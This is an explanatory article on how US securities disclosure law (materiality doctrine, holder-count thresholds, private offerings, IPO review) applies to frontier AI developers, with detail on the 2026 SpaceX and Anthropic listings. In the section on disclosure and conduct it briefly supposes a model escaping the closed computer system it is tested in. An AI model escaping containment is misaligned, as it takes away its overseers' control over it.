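# Securities disclosure rules and frontier AI developers

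## What securities law asks of a company, and what it does not

American securities disclosure rules set out what a company must tell the people who buy its shares and bonds. They are based on two acts of Congress. The Securities Act of 1933 covers the first sale of securities to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers later trading and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write and enforce the detailed rules. A company subject to these rules must describe its business, its finances and the risks to both.

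The rules now apply to several frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, followed on 19 November with the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google and Meta belong to groups that have been publicly traded for many years. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. It has filed a confidential draft of its offering document with the SEC, but its chief executive has postponed the sale to 2027, as Garfinkle reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026).

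A developer owes these duties to investors. The duties may also affect how it builds and releases its systems, but legislators did not have that in mind when they wrote the statutes.

### Disclosure without approval

When President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for a securities law in March 1933, some American states already let officials reject offerings they thought unsound. Roosevelt instead proposed, in *Message to Congress on Federal Supervision of Investment Securities* (1933), that the federal government do nothing that people might read as approving or guaranteeing a security, and that the seller carry "the burden of telling the whole truth". He told reporters the same day that a company with an honest but risky plan for a gold mine should be free to sell shares in it, provided the public knows that the mine is a gamble (Roosevelt, *Excerpts from the Press Conference*, 1933).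 Joseph Kennedy (1934), the SEC's first chairman, told an audience the following year that the Act "does not advise; it does not approve".

The SEC's powers over a new offering follow the same idea. Before a company first sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement, which takes effect under section 8 of the Securities Act on the twentieth day after filing, or sooner if the SEC agrees. The SEC can refuse to let the statement take effect if it is on its face "incomplete or inaccurate in any material respect". It can also issue a stop order at any time if the statement misstates a material fact or omits one that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. While the SEC considers a stop order, its officers may demand the company's books and question people under oath. The company can resolve either a refusal or a stop order by amending the statement as the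 order directs.

None of these grounds concerns what the company makes. The closest the section comes is requiring the SEC to weigh "the public interest" when it lets a statement take effect early, and the agency does not treat that as permission to judge the business. Its Division of Corporation Finance, whose staff read the filings, "does not evaluate the merits of any transaction", according to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019).

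SEC staff conduct most of the review by letter. They send comments asking the company to explain, revise or add something, and the company answers. Once it has resolved every comment, it asks the SEC to declare the registration statement effective. The letters become public no sooner than 20 business days after that. The SEC can hold up an offering this way for weeks or months, but only over the quality of the document. Suppose a developer's prospectus stated that its next model might help someone make a biological weapon, and that its engineers had no reliable way to prevent this. Staff could ask what the company had tested, how likely it thought the outcome was and what the financial consequences would be. Once the company had put full and accurate answers in the prospectus, staff would have no further ground to object.

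Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful representations* (2019), an effective registration does not count as an SEC finding that the document is true or that the security is a good investment, and it is unlawful to tell a buyer that it does.

### The documents

A company meets five main documents, roughly in this order.

| Document | When the company files it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement (Form S-1) | Before it first sells shares to the public | The prospectus: the business, its risks, its finances, its managers and its plans for the money |
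| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Once a year | The same ground brought up to date, with audited accounts |
| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | After each of the first three quarters | Interim accounts and material developments since the annual report |
| Current report (Form 8-K) | Within days of certain events | The event, such as a major contract, a change of control or a director's departure; also voluntary announcements |
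| Proxy statement | Before a shareholder vote | What shareholders need to know to vote on directors, pay, mergers and other proposals |

A company may submit its first draft of the S-1 to the SEC confidentially, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had done so. The quarterly report may change, because in the spring of 2026 the SEC was considering whether to keep requiring quarterly earnings.

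Two sets of SEC rules govern what goes into these documents. Regulation S-X covers the financial statements and Regulation S-K covers nearly everything else, so S-K is the one that matters to a reader interested in AI safety. *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026), by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, is a useful account of S-K, though the committee, a research group with members from finance, business, law and academia, wants the SEC to trim the rules. S-K has more than 100 line items, which are fixed requirements for specific information such as properties, lawsuits, executive pay and important contracts. They fill about 300 pages, and a company has to answer most of them whether or not the answer matters to investors. One of the most important is Management's Discussion and Analysis, in which executives explain the results and where the company's cash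 will come from.

Risk factors are statements of what makes an investment speculative or risky. The company decides which risks are material enough to include and how to describe them. No line item is specific to AI, and Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has warned that "disclosure checklists" are no substitute for judging what is material. Much of what a listed developer tells investors about the dangers of its models therefore depends on what "material" means.

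### What counts as material

The definition of a material fact comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a dispute over a takeover. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and filled five of the ten seats on its board. TSC's board then proposed to sell the company's assets to National, and the two firms sent shareholders a joint proxy statement recommending the deal. Northway, a shareholder, sued over omissions from the statement, including the fact that National's president was chairman of TSC's board. The appeals court sided with Northway, reasoning that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important.

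The Supreme Court thought this standard too low and reversed. It held that an omitted fact is material if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable ..." in deciding how to vote. In other words, disclosing it must be likely to have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to a reasonable investor. Northway did not have to prove that anyone would have voted differently.

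Justice Thurgood Marshall insisted on "would" because he worried that if trivial omissions could bring heavy liability, managers would protect themselves by burying shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information". Paul Atkins cited the passage in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* in January 2026, when he ordered a review of rules that he said had grown from the size of a gym locker to that of an AI data center.

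The facts of the case also show how the total mix affects materiality. Because shareholders could already read about the 34% stake and the five directors in the proxy statement, the Court could not call the chairmanship so obviously important that no trial was needed. Had the companies hidden the stake and the directors as well, the statement would have been misleading as a matter of law. A developer that publishes long technical reports on its models' dangerous abilities could similarly argue that one more worrying test result adds little to what investors can already find.

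*TSC* dealt with facts that already existed. Much of what people fear from AI may never happen, and the relevant case for such uncertain events is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. From September 1976 its officers discussed a merger with another firm, Combustion Engineering, and during 1977 and 1978 Basic publicly denied three times that any merger negotiations were under way. In December 1978 its board accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued under Rule 10b-5, the antifraud rule, which bans materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling any security.

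The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the clear line that Basic's lawyers wanted, under which merger talks would become material only once the parties had agreed on price and structure. One argument for the line was that news of tentative talks might mislead investors into false optimism. The Court replied, quoting an appeals judge, that this argument "assumes that investors are nitwits". The materiality of an uncertain event depends on weighing the probability that it will occur against its magnitude for the company.

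For a hypothetical AI developer worth $1 trillion, a 90% chance of a $100 million fine is an expected loss of $90 million. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that wipes out its entire value is an expected loss of $1 billion, about eleven times as much. The developer therefore cannot treat a catastrophe as immaterial merely because it is unlikely.

In Basic v. Levinson, the Supreme Court said to balance an event's probability and magnitude, rather than multiply them, and both are hard to assess for an AI disaster. To judge how likely a merger was, the Court suggested looking at board resolutions, instructions to investment banks and the negotiations themselves. There are no comparable records of how likely a model is to cause a disaster, and specialists' estimates differ enormously. The Court measured magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity", so an accident that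 costs outsiders $50 billion matters only to the extent that it also hurts the company, through damages, lost customers or new regulation. A terrible accident can therefore count for little under the test if outsiders bear most of the cost.

In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug manufacturer argued that reports of harm to its users could not be material until there were enough of them to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court again declined to adopt a bright-line rule, as the law firm Proskauer explains in its summary. An AI developer with a handful of troubling incidents is in a comparable position, and could not treat them as immaterial just because there are few of them.

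A company doesn't always have to disclose a material fact, though newcomers to the subject often confuse materiality with a duty to disclose. The U.S. Supreme Court treated them separately in *Basic*, where the shareholders complained of false denials and the appeals court had found no general duty to disclose the merger talks. A company may withhold a material fact until a form it must file covers that fact, or until one of its own statements would be misleading without it.

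### From a fact to a change in conduct

Neither statute requires a company to make a safer product. If disclosure affects how a frontier developer behaves, it does so through a series of people reacting to one another, and any of them may fail to react. For example, engineers at a listed developer might learn from a test that a new model can escape the closed computer system in which they run it.

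A company can only disclose a problem it knows about, so one that never runs the test has nothing to report. If it does find a problem, someone has to write it down in a form that reaches the executives who sign the filings. Lawyers call the procedures for this "disclosure controls", and they can fail without anyone meaning to hide anything. Where a securities lawyer would see a risk factor, an engineer may see a bug that a colleague fixed the same afternoon. SEC staff are a weak check on these failures. They review each company's annual report at least once every three years, but the agency's inspector general, SEC OIG (2025), counted more than 7,400 companies on their list. A routine review also starts from what the company filed, so staff have little chance of noticing that a test is missing if nobody outside the company has heard of it.

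Next the company has to *publish* the fact. Its executives may decide that the escape was not material, or that no form requires them to disclose it yet. They may also describe it so vaguely that no reader could guess what happened, for example by warning only that AI models can behave unexpectedly.

Once the fact is public, investors can use it in several ways. They can *price* it, paying less for the shares if they think the escape will cost the company money. The U.S. Supreme Court relied in *Basic* on studies suggesting that prices in well-developed markets reflect all public information, although two of the six justices who took part did not join that part of the opinion. Even in such a market, the price may not fall as a safety advocate would like, because investors may not care about harm to other people, and some may take the escape as a sign of how capable the model is.

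Shareholders can also vote on what they learn, for instance by opposing directors. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *TSC* that the purpose of the proxy rules is informed voting, but information is of little use to shareholders whom the founders can outvote. Investors can sue as well. In *Basic*, the Court called private suits "an essential tool" for enforcing the 1934 Act, and it made them practicable by allowing investors to sue as a group without each proving that he or she had relied on the false statement. But investors can sue only over deception, so a developer that described the escape accurately and then did nothing about it would have a good defense to a claim of securities fraud.

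The most important link for safety is the last, in which managers anticipate all of this and strengthen the containment before they have anything embarrassing to disclose. But they have cheaper options, such as rewording the filing, running fewer tests or discouraging engineers from putting results in writing. Some evidence already suggests that fear of lawsuits changes what companies write. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation reports that companies pad their risk factors to defend against investors' claims. The SEC urged companies to cut the boilerplate in 2020, but the average number of risk factors per company kept rising, to nearly 32 in 2023.

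## Working out which developers must report

None of these steps can begin unless the company has to file reports at all. An American company does if the answer to any of three questions is yes, according to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024):

1. Has it sold securities to the public under a registration statement?
2. Does it list its securities on a US exchange?
3. Does it have more than $10 million in total assets, and a class of shares with at least 2,000 holders of record or at least 500 who are not accredited investors?

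The first question covers bonds as well as shares. Accredited investors are, roughly, institutions and people the SEC considers able to protect themselves. An individual usually qualifies with an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home. About 13% of Americans qualify, according to the summary of an SEC staff report in Free Writings (2026).

Lawyers call the third question the section 12(g) test, after its place in the 1934 Act. Under rules that the SEC adopted in 2016, a company counts its holders on the last day of its fiscal year and has 120 days to register if it is over either limit. Once registered, it files the same annual, quarterly and current reports as a listed company, even if its shares never trade on an exchange.

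A company's value, its revenue and the abilities of its models are not part of the test. Any frontier developer has more than $10 million in assets, so whether one that has never sold shares to the public must report depends only on how many holders it has. Moini complains in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* that a company with 200 institutional holders and a $500 billion valuation would fall below the threshold. OpenAI was worth $852 billion when it submitted its confidential draft in June 2026 and had not yet disclosed how much money it was making, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

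### Counting the holders

A holder of record is a person or organization listed in the company's records as an owner of its shares. Under eCFR's *Definition of securities "held of record"*, a corporation, partnership or trust generally counts as one holder, however many people have money in it. The company may also leave out of the count anyone who received shares under an employee compensation plan, if it did not have to register those shares.

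Suppose an invented developer, Tallow AI, is worth $400 billion and has a single class of shares.

| Who has money in Tallow | Investors | Holders that count |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 4 | 4 |
| Current and former employees, through the stock plan | 6,000 | 0 |
| Venture funds, other institutions and technology companies | 50 | 50 |
| Individuals who bought shares directly from Tallow | 260 | 260 |
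| Outsiders who bought shares from employees | 150 | 150 |
| People who invested through 12 pooled vehicles | 9,000 | 12 |
| Total | 15,464 | 476 |

Tallow has 476 holders, below the limit of 2,000. If 30 of the individual buyers are not accredited, it is also well below the limit of 500 non-accredited holders. It can then answer no to the third question even though it has more than 15,000 investors. Before Congress changed the test in 2012, the limit was 500 holders of any kind, and employees counted. Tallow would have had 6,476 holders under that test and would have had to register.

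The outsiders who bought from employees count toward the limits because the exclusion covers only people who received their shares through the plan. Tallow therefore has a reason to control whom its staff sell to. A real company with several classes of shares could have more shareholders than Tallow before reaching the limits, because the limits apply to each class separately.

A company generally need not look behind the names in its records, according to an SEC staff interpretation that PwC (2008) reproduces. But if it knows, or has reason to know, that investors use a form of holding primarily to get around the registration requirement, it must count the people behind it. For Tallow, one such vehicle with 1,600 investors would be enough to trigger the requirement, since 475 other holders plus 1,600 makes 2,075. The SEC and private litigants have rarely invoked this exception, and courts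 have said little about what it means.

In 2011, Facebook was nearing the old limit of 500 shareholders of record when Goldman Sachs offered clients a stake through a single investment vehicle. Commentators asked whether the vehicle was designed to avoid registration. Facebook went public the following year, before the courts had settled the question.

AI developers have since raised money in the same way on a larger scale. In 2024, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures pooled money from many small investors in one $750 million vehicle to invest in Anthropic (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A fund with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to list its own shares on Nasdaq (Bloomberg, *Fund Holding Anthropic, OpenAI Stakes Plans Nasdaq Listing*, 2026). Once it listed, any number of people could buy those shares, and the fund would remain one holder on each developer's books.

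The law professor Anat Alon-Beck argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles* (2026) that keeping the official count low was deliberate, and that companies tolerated special purpose vehicles while they were useful. On 11 May 2026 OpenAI warned that unauthorized transfers of its shares through such vehicles might be invalid, and Anthropic said it would treat transfers its board had not approved as void. Alon-Beck reads the announcements as a cleanup before going public.

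Her account of the effect is persuasive, but she gives no holder count for either company, and the evasion rule depends on a vehicle's primary purpose. Anthropic needed more money than most venture funds could supply, which gave Menlo another reason for its vehicle. The rule would be hard to apply to a company with an explanation like that, even if the company also welcomed the lower holder count.

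### Raising money in private

A company that sells shares must either register the sale or qualify for an exemption. Private developers rely mainly on two exemptions, one for investors and one for staff.

The exemption for investors is Rule 506 of Regulation D. Under Rule 506(b), a company may raise unlimited sums from any number of accredited investors and up to 35 others, as long as it does not advertise. Rule 506(c) permits advertising, but every buyer must be accredited and the company must take reasonable steps to verify that they are. A sale to accredited investors alone requires no prospectus and no set list of disclosures.

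Rule 701 lets a private company pay its staff in shares or options. In any 12 months, it can issue up to $1 million worth, 15% of its total assets or 15% of the class of shares, whichever is largest. A company that sells more than $10 million of shares or options under the rule in 12 months must give the recipients financial statements and a description of the risks. A large private developer may therefore already have written something like risk factors, but only its employees are entitled to read them.

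The public gets a Form D, a short notice due within 15 days of the first sale under Regulation D. It lists the company's executives and directors, the size of the offering, the amount sold so far and the number of investors. The company can decline to state its revenue, and the form has no space for describing what its products might do. Crowdfund Insider's *SEC Shares Exempt Offering Numbers* points out that issuers do not have to report the final amount raised, so the form may not show the total.

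Investors can bargain for more information, and large ones commonly obtain regular accounts, an annual budget and the right to question management, in exchange for keeping what they learn confidential. A fund putting $1 billion into a developer could also demand the results of its safety tests. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires such a company to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has pursued that purpose, but it need not publish the report.

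The antifraud rule also applies to private sales. It covers what a developer says when it pitches to investors and when investors buy shares from its staff. A private developer can still keep quiet about a failed safety test, unless its silence makes something it told investors misleading.

The SEC has investigated OpenAI on this ground. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". He returned within two weeks. The SEC subpoenaed the company in December and examined Altman's internal communications to see whether investors had been misled, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Bloomberg's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024). According to ABI's account, one person told the Journal that the agency had not pointed to any particular statement as misleading,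 and others saw the inquiry as a predictable response to the board's accusation. Meanwhile OpenAI was pitching investors on buying existing shares at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion.

In March 2024 OpenAI published the conclusions of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm found that concern about the company's statements to investors had not prompted the board's dismissal decision. That doesn't establish that every statement was accurate, and WilmerHale was working for OpenAI. No outcome of the SEC's inquiry had become public by early December 2026. The SEC often closes investigations without accusing anyone, as OODA Loop notes in its summary of the Journal's report, so the absence of charges reveals little about what investigators found.

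### Where the main developers stand

The table applies the test to fourteen companies. The last column gives the date of listing or, for a private company, the date of the latest information on its status.

| Company | Market | What it must file | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (owns Google DeepMind) | Nasdaq | Full SEC reports: 10-K, 10-Q, 8-K | Listed August 2004 |
| Microsoft | Nasdaq | Full SEC reports | Listed March 1986 |
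| Meta | Nasdaq | Full SEC reports | Listed May 2012 |
| Amazon | Nasdaq | Full SEC reports | Listed May 1997 |
| SpaceX (owns xAI) | Nasdaq | Full SEC reports | Listed June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Nasdaq | Full SEC reports | Listed 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | None | Form D for private sales | Private, December 2026 |
| Alibaba | New York and Hong Kong | SEC reports for foreign companies: 20-F, 6-K; Hong Kong reports | Listed September 2014 (New York), November 2019 (Hong Kong) |
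| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Hong Kong | Hong Kong annual and half-year reports | Listed January 2026 |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong | Hong Kong annual and half-year reports | Listed January 2026 |
| Moonshot | None | No regular public reports; confidential application in Hong Kong | Private, September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | None | No regular public reports to investors | Private, September 2026 |
| ByteDance | None | No regular public reports to investors | Private, early 2026 |
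| Mistral | None | No regular public reports to investors | Private, early 2026 |

Grinstein (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* that SpaceX was due to begin trading on 12 June. PitchBook (2026) lists xAI as part of SpaceX, with a value of $250 billion. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

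Among the Chinese companies, Moonshot is the most likely to change rows soon. It applied to list in Hong Kong after unwinding a structure headed by an overseas holding company (Osawa, *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*). A week later it was reportedly considering Shanghai as well (Ruberry, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, 2026). Shanghai requires quarterly reports, so a dual listing would give investors more frequent figures than Hong Kong alone. Neither listing would by itself bring Moonshot under the SEC's reporting rules. DeepSeek publishes no accounts for investors, though it was worth about $74 billion in September, more than the listed Zhipu at $66 billion (China Money Network, *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise*, 2026).

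Foreign companies can also meet the 12(g) test if enough people hold their shares, but the SEC exempts those with fewer than 300 shareholders living in the United States. It also exempts many that list abroad and publish their home-market reports in English, so a company like Zhipu can have American shareholders without filing anything with the SEC.

Even a full set of SEC reports may contain little about AI if the developer is part of a very large group, because materiality depends on the whole company, as the Supreme Court held in *Basic*. Suppose a model causes an accident that costs its maker $3 billion. For an independent developer worth $100 billion, the loss is 3% of its value and would be hard to dismiss as unimportant to investors. For a group worth $3 trillion, it is 0.1%, about as much as the share price might move in a few minutes of ordinary trading. The group's lawyers could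 reasonably conclude that it need not report the accident, even though the harm to outsiders is the same.

SEC staff have warned companies since 1999 not to treat any numerical cutoff as conclusive. An accident that cost a group little money could still be material if it threatened the group's main business or exposed it to new regulation. Investors also care a great deal about AI at these companies, so the groups cannot treat their whole AI business as immaterial. The gap mostly affects individual facts, such as a bad test result, a stolen model or the budget of a safety team.

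Accounts have a similar limit. A group must break down its results by segment, meaning the divisions that its top executives use to run the business, and an AI laboratory is not necessarily one of them. In its annual report for 2024, Alphabet put the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities" with other shared and corporate costs, so readers could not tell from this what Google DeepMind spent. The problem is probably smaller at SpaceX. ABC News reported that the company pitched itself to investors as an AI-focused space company, so it would struggle to argue that xAI is a minor part of its business.

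Large shareholders occasionally reveal something about a private developer. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and must include its share of OpenAI's losses in its own results, so its report for July to September 2025 showed that OpenAI had reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. Outsiders could use the figure to estimate OpenAI's total loss, but not to learn anything about its models.

Alibaba's entry in the table reflects another gap, the lighter reporting rules for foreign companies. A foreign company listed in the United States can usually file as a "foreign private issuer", unless Americans hold most of its voting shares and it also has strong ties to the country, such as a mostly American management. A foreign private issuer files an annual report, Form 20-F, within four months of the end of its financial year. It doesn't have to file a 10-Q or 8-K or follow the SEC's proxy rules.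 Between annual reports, it uses Form 6-K to pass on important information that it has published, or had to publish, elsewhere. The exchanges also require half-year figures. Alibaba chooses to publish quarterly results anyway, but if one of its models escaped a test environment, the timing of any announcement would depend mainly on Hong Kong's rules.

### Why companies stay private

Private offerings under Regulation D raised $588 billion in 2009 and nearly $2.4 trillion in 2025, when there were 34,553 of them, according to an SEC release on Mondo Visione. That is a fourfold increase before adjusting for inflation, but most of the money went to investment funds. Free Writings reports that operating companies raised $402 billion under Rule 506 in the year to June 2025, about a sixth of the 2025 total. The total also counts some money twice, since a fund can raise $1 billion under Regulation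 D and then invest it in a developer that reports the same $1 billion.

A well-known study connects this growth to the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996, which exempted many private sales from state securities laws. Before the act, a private investment fund with more than 100 investors had to register and follow rules like those for mutual funds. The act let funds take any number of investors without registering, provided each was rich enough (at least $5 million in investments for an individual).

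In *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2018) compared older and younger American startups with venture capital backing before and after 1996. They expected the act to help older startups most, because these need larger sums from more investors in more states. The older startups became more likely to attract investors from other states and better able to raise large rounds, and the effect on out-of-state investment was stronger where state laws had differed most. Funds that invest in older startups grew 40% more than those that invest in young ones. This result held when they left out information technology funds, so the internet boom is unlikely to explain it.

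Startups at least four years old raised $1.3 billion privately in 1995 and $33 billion in 2015, according to the NBER's *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs* (2020). The share of startups that eventually went public fell from 26% for those that first raised money in 1994 to 2–3% for those that started in 2000 or later.

The evidence that the act caused the whole drop is weaker than the evidence that it increased private funding. Startups founded in 2000 faced the collapse of internet shares, and other researchers attribute the drop to the growing advantages of selling to a larger firm. The 2018 draft called deregulation "a key driver" of the decline. In the abstract of the later version, Ewens and Farre-Mensa call the act "one of a number of factors", which fits their results better.

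They also looked at who wants to stay private. Founders with larger stakes might run better companies, so the two economists used differences in founders' stakes that came from how much money state pension funds had available when a startup first raised capital. Startups whose founders had kept a larger stake for this reason were less likely to go public or find a buyer. The economists interpret this to mean that founders prefer to keep control and use their bargaining power to do so, while venture investors want a listing so they can cash out.

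OpenAI gave a similar explanation in June 2026, saying it wanted to do things that were "likely easier as a private company". According to PitchBook, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had favored a 2027 listing since the previous autumn, partly because of the burden of public reporting. She also told the Associated Press in April that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets", which matters a lot to a company that has to pay for so much computing.

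Frontier developers may need more money than the private market that Ewens and Farre-Mensa described can supply. In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion privately, nearly as much as all the older startups in their data raised in 2015. Investors showed less interest than OpenAI had hoped. EconoTimes reported on 1 December that the company had cut its target to at most $20 billion and had not yet completed the round.

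## Taking a developer through a public offering

SpaceX and Anthropic both went public in 2026, while OpenAI has put off doing so. Each company first dealt with the SEC privately, then published its registration statement, and its shares began trading a little over three weeks later.

| Step | SpaceX | Anthropic | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential draft | 30 March 2026 | 1 June 2026 | SEC staff read a nearly complete prospectus |
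| Public registration statement | 20 May | 26 October | Everyone can read it, including competitors |
| Earliest day for the roadshow | 4 June | 10 November | Investors hear the executives' pitch |
| First trade | 12 June | 19 November | Everyone sees a market price |
| SEC comment letters | 13 July | About 17 December at the earliest | Everyone can read what the staff asked |
| First periodic report | 4 August (10-Q) | Due by 31 March 2027 (10-K) | Shareholders get the first accounts since the prospectus |

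The private stage lasted 51 days for SpaceX and 147 for Anthropic. Anthropic's comment letters may show how much of the difference came from the SEC's review.

### The draft and the staff's questions

Congress created confidential review in 2012 so that a company would not have to publish sensitive information about an offering it might delay or withdraw, as The National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026) explains. Congress meant it for smaller companies, but SEC staff opened it to companies of any size in 2017. If a company drops the offering before filing publicly, its draft stays secret.

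At this stage outsiders may learn only that a draft exists. Anthropic gave no financial figures in its notice of 1 June and said that it had not set a price or a number of shares. It issued the notice under Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering as long as it says very little else. The public learned of SpaceX's draft from Reuters, two days after the company submitted it. Reuters reported a valuation above $1.75 trillion, but nobody outside could check the company's finances for another seven weeks.

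SEC staff sent SpaceX their first letter on 24 April, 25 days after the draft. It contained 56 comments, according to *Post-mortem* (McKenna and Usvyatsky, 2026), an analysis of the correspondence by two writers on corporate accounting. In a recent Deloitte sample of 50 offerings, the average first letter had 22 comments and the longest had 45. But other large or unusual companies have received about as many as SpaceX or more, including the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase with 55 and Alibaba with 86. SpaceX's review went to four rounds, which is normal.

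The staff repeatedly asked SpaceX why it did not report monthly active users and similar measures. They also commented on risk factors, shareholders' rights, tax, and the number of years over which SpaceX spreads the cost of its equipment. That number matters a great deal for an AI business, because assuming that its chips will last longer lowers the expenses it reports each year.

A company has to publish its earlier drafts when it files publicly, so anyone can now read SpaceX's March draft, *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026). McKenna and Usvyatsky compared it with the public version in May, before the letters came out, and tried to infer what the staff had asked. Several of their inferences were correct. But some of the staff's comments had led to no change in the text, so no comparison could have revealed them. Comparing drafts will therefore miss any point that a company persuaded the staff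 to drop.

### What Anthropic's filing brought out

Until 26 October, most of what the public knew about Anthropic's finances came from its own announcements and leaks. The prospectus had to contain audited annual accounts, the main shareholders and the terms of important contracts, although a company may black out some commercial details. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026.

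The accounts also helped readers interpret Anthropic's loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traced the loss to notes that investors could convert into shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Its cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion. By his count, it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

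Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) disclosed on its cover who would control the company. A trust would elect most of the board, and a single share held by the founders' company would carry 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

SpaceX, whose prospectus appeared five months before Anthropic's, had already disclosed one of Anthropic's largest contracts. Anthropic was paying SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing capacity through May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. A supplier that goes public can therefore reveal information that a private developer has kept secret.

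The first public version of Anthropic's S-1 had blanks for the price and the number of shares, which is usual. It also lacked full results for the third quarter, which had ended 26 days earlier. Some readers suspected that Anthropic was hiding the results. Mowshowitz thought the company had not had time to prepare accounts that met the required standard, and he expected them in the next amendment.

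Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. SEC accounting rules would have required it to update its accounts anyway. Under Regulation S-X, accounts to the end of June go out of date for an offering like this one on 12 November, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading. If Anthropic had completed its sale before 12 November, it could have left out the full quarterly accounts, but it would still have had to disclose any material downturn.

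In the new figures, Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen to $17 billion, but growth had slowed from 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million had become a loss of $567 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, had earlier put revenue at $16.8 billion and the adjusted operating margin at 11%, while Anthropic reported a margin of 15%.

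A prospectus needs audited accounts only for full years, so auditors did not have to examine the quarter in which Anthropic's revenue was nearly four times its total for all of 2025.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the same amendment contained new text on AI safety. Anthropic may have added it voluntarily or because SEC staff asked for it. The comment letters could show which, and they would be the first direct evidence of whether the staff press a frontier developer on the dangers of its models.

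### Selling the shares

A company must make its registration statement public at least 15 days before the roadshow, the series of presentations in which executives and bankers pitch the shares to investors. SpaceX waited exactly 15 days before launching its roadshow on 4 June. It offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 each, or about $75 billion in all, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

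The SEC also limits what a company may say outside the prospectus, so that publicity does not sell the shares before investors can read the full document. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping". The National Law Review notes that in the offerings of Google and the coupon company Groupon, the SEC looked into interviews and leaked internal messages that did not match the prospectus.

Under these limits, a company can still publish the kind of factual information it regularly gives its customers. A developer can keep issuing technical reports on new models, for example, but its lawyers may advise the chief executive against a round of interviews about how powerful the next one will be. OpenAI seems to have been less cautious than Anthropic here. At about the time OpenAI announced its confidential draft, Sam Altman published a separate statement of the company's goals, including an automated AI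 researcher and faster economic growth, ABC News reported.

Large institutions can learn more about an offering than ordinary investors can, and learn it earlier. Since 2019 the SEC has let any company gauge their interest in private, even before it files. Ordinary investors have to wait for the prospectus, but companies now put much of the roadshow online for them. SpaceX built a website for its offering and filed screenshots of it with the SEC as its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), the legal name for sales material outside the prospectus. Anthropic posted a roadshow video in eleven chapters, including one on its frontier and safety research.

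Next, the registration statement has to take effect. By default, this happens automatically after 20 days, which would be awkward for a company that has not settled its price. Anthropic therefore put a standard paragraph on the cover of its S-1 that postpones the date until the company or the SEC acts. The paragraph gives SEC staff much of their practical power, because a company that uses it normally waits until they have no more questions. A company could remove it and let the 20 days run, but would then risk a stop order. Investors who later sue over the prospectus rely on its contents at the time the registration statement took effect.

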